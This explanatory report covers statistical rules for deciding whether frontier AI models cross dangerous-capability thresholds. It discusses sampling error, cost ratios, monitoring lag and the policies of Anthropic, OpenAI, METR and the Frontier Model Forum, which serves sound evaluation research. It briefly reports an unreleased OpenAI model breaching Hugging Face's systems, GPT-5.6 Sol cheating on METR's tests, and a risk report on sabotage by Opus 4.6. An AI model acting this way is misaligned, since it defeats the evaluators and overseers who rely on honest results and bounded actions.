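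Suppose the developer allows 5 points for better elicitation and 3 for further training. The trigger falls from 37% to 29% with 40 tasks, and from 46% to 38% with 400. At 400 tasks, these two allowances make up two thirds of the margin, and adding more tasks can't reduce them. The 5 points for elicitation are hard to justify statistically, since they have to come from experiments that vary the elicitation, or from judgement. But leaving them out means assuming that the test already brought out everything the model can do.

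### When more testing is worth the delay

More testing is valuable only if it could change the decision. A checkpoint that solves 5 of 40 tasks is so clearly below 50% that another 400 tasks would almost certainly not change the decision. More testing could change it for the checkpoint with 18 successes. At R = 19, the developer has to treat that checkpoint as having crossed the threshold, even though there is a 73% probability that this is a false alarm. A perfect test would therefore save, on average, at most 73% of the cost of a false alarm.

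A real test reduces the expected loss by less than a perfect test would. With 40 more tasks, the checkpoint would pass if it solved 14 or fewer, which has a probability of about 21%. After subtracting the expected loss from crossings that the longer test would miss, the expected reduction is about an eighth of the loss from a false alarm. With 360 more tasks, the chance of passing rises to 54% and the expected reduction rises to just under half of the loss from a false alarm.

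The developer can weigh these figures against the delay from running more tasks. If a false alarm means six months of unnecessary restrictions, and a week of delay is as bad as a week of restrictions, the 40 extra tasks are worth running if they take less than about three weeks, and the 360 if they take less than about twelve. Both limits are shorter if the tests are expensive. Under the upper-bound rule, the developer has to plan any such extension in advance, as in the earlier tests for absence.

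*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) calculates a similar break-even point for materials science. Published models predicted whether materials were stable, but the decision depended on another property, the band gap. Decisions based on the benchmark alone were wrong for about 20% of candidates. Measuring the band gap of the ambiguous candidates was worthwhile as long as one measurement cost less than 20.7% as much as a wrong decision. That measurement settled the question, whereas an AI developer who adds more tasks of the same kind still has whatever bias the first 40 had. If weak elicitation is the main worry, the time is better spent on new tools and prompts.

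Evaluators often can't do as much testing as the calculation calls for. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), outside testers sometimes get days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Larger tests also need more and more computing power.

### Staged access

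A developer can limit access to a model instead of fully releasing or withholding it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the expected harm from a model by an exposure factor that depends on how people can use it. The factor is 1 for a public API, an interface through which any customer can send the model requests. It is lower if only approved users have access, and can be higher if the developer publishes the model's weights, since anyone can then copy the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards.

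In the cost rule, the exposure factor multiplies R. Suppose R is 19 for a public API and the factor for approved users is 0.1. R for approved users is then 1.9, so the developer can give them access if the probability of a crossing is below 34%. The checkpoint with 18 successes has a 27% probability, so the developer can release it to approved users but not to the public. If publishing the weights had a factor of 5, the probability would have to be below about 1%. A model with 14 successes has a 3% probability, so the developer could offer it through a public API but should keep its weights private.

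These factors are invented, and Anterola and colleagues stress that theirs are assumptions too. The calculation also makes limited access look slightly too attractive, because withholding a model from a few approved users sacrifices less benefit than withholding it from everyone, so R falls by less than the exposure factor implies. Still, limited access reduces the benefit lost during each week of further testing, because the most valuable uses can begin while the evaluators finish.

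### Whether safety or danger needs proof

The upper-bound rule requires evidence that a model is safe, since an uncertain result leads to restrictions. The opposite policy would restrict a model only if the lower bound on its true rate were above the threshold. With 40 tasks, that takes at least 26 successes. A model with a true rate of 60% would score that high only 32% of the time, so it would usually go unrestricted. The two policies lead to different decisions for every score from 15 to 25, including the checkpoint's 18.

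People who want proof of safety point out that a model's failures are weaker evidence than its successes. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, the tasks a model completes set a lower bound on its abilities, whereas its failures may only reflect weak elicitation. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already have to show that their systems are safe. They write a *safety case*, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Lee and colleagues explain that this is harder for AI because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, while an aircraft's designers specify in advance how it should behave.

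A burden of proof also forces developers to commit in advance to how they will interpret evaluation results. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticizes OpenAI for not explaining which biology results would have changed its conclusion about a model. Under the upper-bound rule, everyone would know before the evaluation which results would change the conclusion.

The main objection is that the rule makes passing harder when the test is small, regardless of the model's capability. The table shows what is required to pass at a 50% threshold.

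| Tasks | Highest score that clears a model | Cleared at a true rate of 35% | Cleared at a true rate of 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 9% | 2% |
| 40 | 14 | 57% | 13% |
| 100 | 41 | 91% | 24% |
| 400 | 183 | almost 100% | 64% |

The rule can flag nearly every model when a developer tests several capabilities. If a model has a true rate of 35% on each of five capabilities, and the developer tests each with 40 separate tasks, the model will fail at least one test 94% of the time.

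*The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how many acceptable models strict rules reject. The main example has 1,000 unacceptable models and 10 acceptable ones, and a model must pass every test. Each test wrongly passes an unacceptable model 30% of the time and wrongly fails an acceptable one 5% of the time. If the tests' errors are independent, 8 tests are enough to ensure that a model that passes them all is 99% likely to be acceptable, and 66% of the acceptable models pass. But tests often share blind spots. If underlying scores on different tests have a correlation of 0.5 among models in the same class, reaching 99% takes 5,182 tests, and fewer than 10% of the acceptable models pass.

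Misjudging the correlation is also dangerous. In a second example with 500 checkpoints and 12 tests, a cleared checkpoint is 94% likely to be acceptable if the correlation is 0.2, but only 62% likely if it is 0.4. Adding tests that resemble the existing ones can therefore make a release rule stricter without making it much safer.

Pollanen's figures come from a mathematical model and depend on how rare acceptable AI models are. If half the pool were acceptable, 4 independent tests would reach the 99% target and keep 81% of the acceptable models. Pollanen considers letting models fail a few tests, but only when all the tests measure the same requirement, so a developer couldn't use this to excuse a failure on biology by pointing to a pass on cyberattacks.

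Supporters of the upper-bound rule can reply that making small tests harder to pass is useful, because the developer decides how much testing to pay for. With 400 tasks per capability, the model in the five-capability example would almost always pass. This argument is strong when the developer runs the tests, but weaker when outside evaluators run them with three days and a usage limit.

Under the cost rule, requiring 95% certainty of danger before acting is the right policy only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a missed crossing. That would be hard to defend if the model might help someone build a biological weapon. Someone who favors the policy would do better to argue that the prior probability of dangerous ability was very low, which the developer can check against results from earlier models.

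### Monitoring that fails through bias or lag

So far the developer has tested one model once. In practice, developers test a series of increasingly capable models and hope to notice when one crosses the threshold. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this process mathematically. It places all dangers on a single scale of severity and estimates a model's danger by the most severe level at which any test detects it. The estimate can suffer from *bias*, the gap between estimated and true danger, and from *lag*, how far AI progresses past a threshold before a test detects the crossing.

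Both depend on the *test sensitivity*, k, the rate at which tests detect danger per unit of severity. If k is constant, the chance that a crossing remains undetected when the true danger is x units past the threshold is

e^(−k × x)

The chance of still having missed the crossing after one unit is 14% with a sensitivity of 2 and 61% with a sensitivity of 0.5. The average bias settles at 1/k, where k is the sensitivity, so it is half a unit in the first case and two units in the second.

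Bova and colleagues show that monitoring deteriorates quickly when the hardest tests are missing. They put the threshold at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. If sensitivity is constant across the scale, even the weaker set of tests eventually misses the crossing less than 10% of the time. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the weaker set misses it 40% of the time and the stronger set about 10%. If the threshold is well above the level where sensitivity drops, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

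A developer that puts all its effort into tests beyond the threshold sees no upward trend on the way there and has no time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers. They warn that competition to release first leaves developers less time and money to design hard tests. Developers under a deadline may also dismiss an early warning as a false positive and spend their effort justifying the dismissal, so even a detected threshold crossing may not lead to action.

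The numbers in this work are illustrative. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations and concluded that it would be difficult to infer a real test's sensitivity from them. They also assume that tests never give false alarms, but the test in the 40-task example does. Suppose a developer tests a series of checkpoints whose true rates are 40%, 45%, 50% and 55%, using 40 new tasks each time and the raw-score rule. There is a 40% chance of a false alarm before the threshold is reached. The test of the 50% checkpoint has a 44% chance of missing the crossing, and there is a 9% chance that both that test and the next miss it. If the developer reuses the same 40 tasks, the results are no longer independent, and a suite that happens to be hard can delay detection for longer.

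### Risk thresholds and the cost ratio

The cost rule requires an estimate of how bad a missed crossing would be, which a capability threshold doesn't include. This is one argument for setting thresholds in terms of risk, as other industries do. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation standard that failures preventing safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. UK regulators consider a nuclear plant's risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

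Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit of this kind makes motivated reasoning harder, because the company has to decide how much harm it will accept before it knows what its model can do. It also lets the company spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm, and avoids committing it to particular safeguards too early. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that many capability thresholds don't specify whether the user is a novice or an expert, although the harm may depend heavily on that. Many also compare a new model with earlier AI systems instead of with what people can do without AI. If the limit allows each release to be 2 points more capable than the last, five releases can add 10 points without any exceeding it.

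The main obstacle is still estimating the risk. For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success, then subtract the harm that would happen without AI. For cybercrime, even the starting figure for worldwide damage, about $500 billion a year, has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any number.

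A small error in measured ability can also become a much larger error in estimated risk. Suppose an attack requires ten tasks in a row and the model has the same chance of success on each. If that chance is 45%, the whole attack succeeds about once in 2,900 attempts. If it is 53%, which is one standard error higher in the 40-task test, the attack succeeds about once in 570. *Nonlinear Amplification of Finite-Sample Uncertainty in Capability-Based Decisions* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) analyzes the same effect in factories. Its formula implies that, at a commonly used quality cutoff, a 1% error in the measured variation between parts changes the predicted defect rate by about 17%.

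Koessler and colleagues also warn that risk thresholds would give companies a reason to produce low estimates of risk, and that someone has to decide how much harm to accept in exchange for a model's benefits. Capability thresholds require the same decision, because a developer who picks a trigger score implies a cost ratio. If developers estimated R roughly, published it and used it to set the trigger, regulators could dispute the judgement directly, while the day-to-day decision could still rest on a test score.

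## How developers and public bodies handle uncertainty at thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no confidence level, sample size or numerical margin for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic says that a developer whose model has reached a threshold should make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. Every three to six months, its experts draft a Risk Report, which discusses whether the company believes its models have crossed each threshold. Other staff look for weak points in the method and gaps in the evidence before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company from outside its management, must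 also approve.

Anthropic used to keep a sixfold buffer in scale between its current models and each threshold. Evaluation results had greater consequences then because, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024. It admitted that it hadn't explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions. It also said nobody could yet predict confidently how large such a buffer should be.

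The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to keep its existing safeguards if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, without defining the distance. Anthropic had a good reason to drop its earlier numerical buffer, which was meant to cover further scaling, because it couldn't justify the number. But a developer can use the number of tasks alone to calculate the part of a margin that covers sampling error, so Anthropic could have kept that part.

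OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability, including cybersecurity and a combined area for biology and chemistry. OpenAI rates models High or Critical when they reach its thresholds in those areas.

### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also inconclusive. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

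When Anthropic is substantially unsure whether a model has passed a threshold, it applies the safeguards. It activated its stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 and has kept improving them since. This is in effect the upper-bound rule from the previous section, but without a bound, so nobody outside the company can tell how much uncertainty is enough to trigger safeguards. Anthropic says the approach has weakened its case for action by governments and competitors, because it is hard to persuade others that a model is dangerous when the company itself is unsure.

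In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force for AI research. It acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its announcement gave no score, sample size or confidence interval.

Anthropic nevertheless published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. Had the model crossed the threshold, the policy would have required a similar document, an affirmative case that Anthropic had identified and reduced the risks from a model with goals of its own. Publishing the report was sensible because writing a document costs far less than withholding a model, so under the cost rule even a small probability that the model crossed the threshold justifies it. Precaution is harder to sustain when the safeguards are expensive.

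### Measuring a doubling in the pace of research

In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 was below both CB-2 and the company's current threshold for automated AI research. A model can reach the research threshold in two ways, one of which is being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Anthropic would expect such a model to score 85% on engineering problems. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%, which is evidence that it doesn't meet this criterion.

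The second way is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which under Anthropic's definition has three parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
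- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective scale, from more computing power and better algorithms together, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold increase. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and says the threshold has been difficult to define in measurable terms. Under the July version, steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if AI tools make it much faster than it would otherwise have been.

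METR's estimate that progress had become 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) is relevant to the first part of the definition. The interval is lopsided, but under reasonable assumptions about the distribution's shape, the probability that the true figure is at least 2 is about 40% to 50%. If the definition had only this part, the threshold would count as crossed under the cost rule whenever missing a crossing was more than about 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The second and third parts depend on judgement, since METR's ratio doesn't establish what caused the acceleration or whether it will continue.

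Using the fastest past rate as the baseline also makes a crossing harder to detect, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high (the winner's curse). Suppose progress had been equally fast in four earlier periods, and each estimate of the rate had a standard error of 15%. The highest of the four estimates would be about 15% too high on average, so a true doubling would look like a speed-up of only about 1.7 times.

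A short record adds further error to estimates of how much progress has sped up. Suppose a capability index used to rise by 1 point a month and now rises by 2, a new model appears every month, and the models' scores typically lie 2 points from the trend line. Even if the old rate is known exactly, six models give a 95% interval of 1.1 to 2.9 for the ratio of the new rate to the old. Twelve models narrow the interval to between 1.7 and 2.3, but that takes another six months, in which the models improve as much as they used to in a year. A developer that decides sooner has to rely on the probability that the rate has doubled.

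### What "cannot rule out" means in numbers

OpenAI has also used precautionary verdicts. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra was Critical. A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

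OpenAI based the verdict on internal evaluations from the preceding few days and on expert assessments. Its announcement didn't include the number of tasks, the success rate or an interval. The definition has no numbers either, so readers can't tell how close Astra was to the threshold.

Suppose OpenAI had interpreted "many" as 20% of all well-defended systems of a certain kind, and had tested Astra on 30 of them chosen at random. With one-sided tests at the 5% level, 2 or fewer successes would rule out a true rate of 20% or more, and 11 or more would show that the rate was above 20%. Any result from 3 to 10 would leave the question open, so "cannot rule out" could describe a model that broke into a tenth of the tested systems or one that broke into a third.

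OpenAI acted on the uncertain verdict by pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extending its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. On 18 August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that many Astra workloads were still on hold. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. On 1 September, it designated Astra Critical. It had already tightened security, so it did not have to leave Astra under weaker controls for the 25 days it took to settle the question.

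These figures help estimate the loss from a false alarm, which the cost rule requires. If Astra had turned out to be below the threshold, OpenAI would have lost several weeks of work and some computing power, much less than it would have lost by abandoning the model. The loss is hard to isolate, though, because some of the measures were a response to a July incident in which a different unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

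That breach led to a dispute about whether OpenAI had passed its own threshold. An expert quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) thought it had, on a plain reading of the threshold, because the model had worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-day exploits. Fortune reported that the framework's language was vague enough to dispute, partly because of the words "of all severity levels". OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold and said it was still reviewing the incident.

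A real intrusion is better evidence that a model can break into a system than a high benchmark score is. But one company's systems are a single target, and the first part of the definition requires many. The second part doesn't say how many targets a model must attack successfully, so one new and fully independent attack might be enough. More data would not settle whether one intrusion meets the definition; OpenAI would have to say what counts. The company was rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

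### METR's rule for uncertain results

METR's example protocol for testing whether a model could cause harm by acting on its own, published in March 2024, gives an explicit rule for borderline scores. If a developer's safety argument requires 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, and the 95% interval includes the threshold, the developer can keep rerunning all the tasks until the interval lies below the threshold, with a correction for stopping early, or treat the model as above the threshold.

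Repeated runs can show only how the model does on the tasks in the test, because they don't reduce the error from the choice of tasks. A developer concerned about what the model could do outside the test has to write new tasks or treat the threshold as crossed.

METR also recommended very conservative thresholds for early tests, because the tests were uncertain and a developer that reached a threshold could pause and gather more information. The developer's first response would therefore often be to run a better evaluation rather than adopt an expensive safeguard. The developer would adjust a score for possible improvements from better elicitation or further training before comparing it with the threshold.

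METR warned that its own advice could let a developer under pressure design the new evaluation to produce the result it wanted, which would defeat the purpose of committing in advance. It called for independent experts to examine new tests and, where possible, for the public to see them.

The protocol defended only one number, which it described as very conservative. It stated that if a model's score was equivalent to tasks that take a human less than an hour, using the model, or training one with up to four times as much effective compute, was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The protocol calculates this score differently from METR's current time horizons, but recent models have reached 12 hours or more, so the one-hour threshold is now mainly a historical example of how quickly an early threshold can stop being useful.

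### Guidance from industry and government

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 guidance on capability assessments describes what its members do and leaves most statistical choices to them. Results "may include" error margins or confidence intervals. The guidance gives no decision rule, but notes that developers may choose to investigate too many models instead of too few, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than doing extra tests. This implies that a missed capability should count for more than an unnecessary investigation, but the Forum doesn't suggest how much more.

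It does recommend more testing as a model gets closer to a threshold. When a model is far below the threshold, a modest rise in scores may need no further investigation, since even a large measurement error wouldn't put the model near it. When the model is close, the developer moves to more demanding methods. A *bottleneck assessment* tests a skill that experts think is holding attackers back, such as laboratory technique. A *threat simulation* has people or models carry out a large part of a realistic attack in a safe form, often with a comparison group that has no access to the model.

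For bottleneck assessments, the Forum describes human expert performance as a natural threshold. If novices with the model still perform well below experts, the developer can take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. This assumes that people below expert level pose no unacceptable risk. The experts' average is also an estimate, so the comparison has two sources of sampling error. Suppose a model scores 18 of 40 and a group of experts averages 55%, with a standard error of 6 points because the group is small. The 10-point gap then has a standard error of about 10 points, compared with about 8 if the experts' average were known exactly.

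The Forum recommends making allowances for other errors. Developers may leave room for better elicitation, or treat a result as valid for a limited time, because users often find better prompts and tools in the months after a release. When developers test an earlier snapshot of a model, they make conservative assumptions about how much it might improve before launch. The Forum also advises caution about negative results from threat simulations, since a larger sample might reveal an effect that noise had hidden. This caution applies, for example, to the biology trial with 153 novices.

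The Forum describes companies that separate the people who run assessments from those who build the model, and sometimes also from those who make the final decision. A named decision-maker has the authority to stop a release and is formally responsible for the remaining risk. The separation limits the influence of deadlines on the testers, but if no standard of evidence was set beforehand, the decision-maker still has to choose how much uncertainty to accept after seeing the result.

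Anthropic says that rules such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act have started to require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the EU's term "systemic risk". It has a separate step for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and sets risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also covers advice from outside experts and who in the company is responsible for managing risk.

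In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has drafted guidance on testing language models with automated benchmarks. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the draft, AI 800-2, covers how evaluators design, carry out and use such tests, and that NIST asked for public comments. Its companion report, AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Better benchmark practice would help with the first stages of an assessment, but less with the verdicts on Mythos 5.1 and Astra, which depended partly on expert judgement.

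### Are the thresholds too vague to test?

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity "pretty vague". It points out that the threshold refers to automating attacks, although AI might give human attackers an enormous boost before it can automate their work. According to the critique, it is also very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need that its safeguards against misuse were adequate.

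Anthropic stopped naming evaluations in advance in 2024, arguing that predefined tests may miss new risks or trigger too early. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic accepts that, with this flexibility, developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, ideally under national regulation with similar standards of evidence in different countries.

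This is a good reason to change the tests, but not to leave out the standard of proof. A developer could replace every task in its suite and still promise to treat a threshold as crossed unless the 95% upper bound lies below it. It could also publish a cost ratio without naming any tests.

A middle course is *preregistration*, in which evaluators write down their method, scoring rules and statistical analysis before they start. The Frontier Model Forum says this can prevent developers from adjusting the criteria once they know the results. It also says preregistration may sometimes be undesirable, because evaluators in such a new field often discover a test's flaws only while running it. But they can correct a flaw openly and report the result under both the original and revised plans, as METR did with its three ways of scoring GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

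### Warning levels below the threshold

Some critics want developers to keep thresholds such as CB-2 but add warning levels below them. They argue that the present thresholds make it too easy to conclude that a model hasn't crossed them. Evaluators need evidence about the whole process, from design to use, to show that a model can substitute for a specialist in developing a new weapon, but they need only one step where the model looks weak to conclude that it can't. Nobody can ethically test the whole process, so some evidence will always be missing.

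Combining several tests makes this asymmetry worse. Suppose a weapon requires five skills, a model has all of them, and the test for each skill has 80% power. If the tests are independent and the developer declares a crossing only when all five detect the skill, it will miss the crossing 67% of the time. In the previous section, a model had to pass five tests to be cleared, and nearly every model failed one. The same set of tests can therefore be very strict or very lenient, depending on whether the developer has to prove that a capability is absent or that it is present.

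The proposed warning levels would be based on results that developers can collect, such as how quickly novices finish a laboratory task or how often an expert has to correct the model. Reaching a warning level would trigger a response the developer had chosen in advance, and the developer would have to justify doing less.

The Frontier Model Forum says many developers may decide in advance how large a rise in performance, or how much time, will trigger a fuller assessment. Anthropic writes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible for automated research. However, its first policy required stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and operate independently, and in 2024 it turned this threshold into a checkpoint that leads only to more testing and faster preparation. It no longer believed that the abilities it had described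 would justify the safeguards.

Anthropic's change suggests that an early warning should trigger a response that takes little effort, so that a developer can make the warning sensitive without false alarms doing much harm. In the 40-task example, the developer could run another 360 tasks whenever a model solves 14 or more. A model exactly at the 50% threshold would trigger the longer test 98% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 25% would trigger it only 10% of the time. That 10% false alarm rate would be much harder to accept if the response were to withhold the model. Someone still has to choose the warning level, and a developer that keeps explaining warnings away gains nothing from having them.

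### When outside evaluators add evidence

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. If Anthropic mistakenly places a model below the threshold, the policy doesn't require a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can still request one, which is a useful safeguard because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's conclusion about the threshold.

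When a review takes place, reviewers must understand how dangerous-capability tests can mislead, and must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The company asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers examine whether the evidence and reasoning are adequate, and say where they disagree. They see the report without most of its redactions, but even a complete report may lack the data needed to check a score.

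Several leading companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that the results are useful. To check a claim that a model scored below a threshold, evaluators need more than permission to use the model. They need the result of every run on every item so that they can correct for tasks that share a source. They also need a list of the other versions and elicitation setups that the developer tried, so that they can tell whether it selected a low score. Finally, they need to know whether the developer fixed the number of runs in advance or stopped when it liked the result.

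An evaluator with a few days and a usage limit may be unable to run enough tasks to show that a model is below a threshold, whatever the results. Even with good access, METR could not get a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. METR had more success with Anthropic's internal data on the pace of progress, which let it include unreleased models in its estimate.
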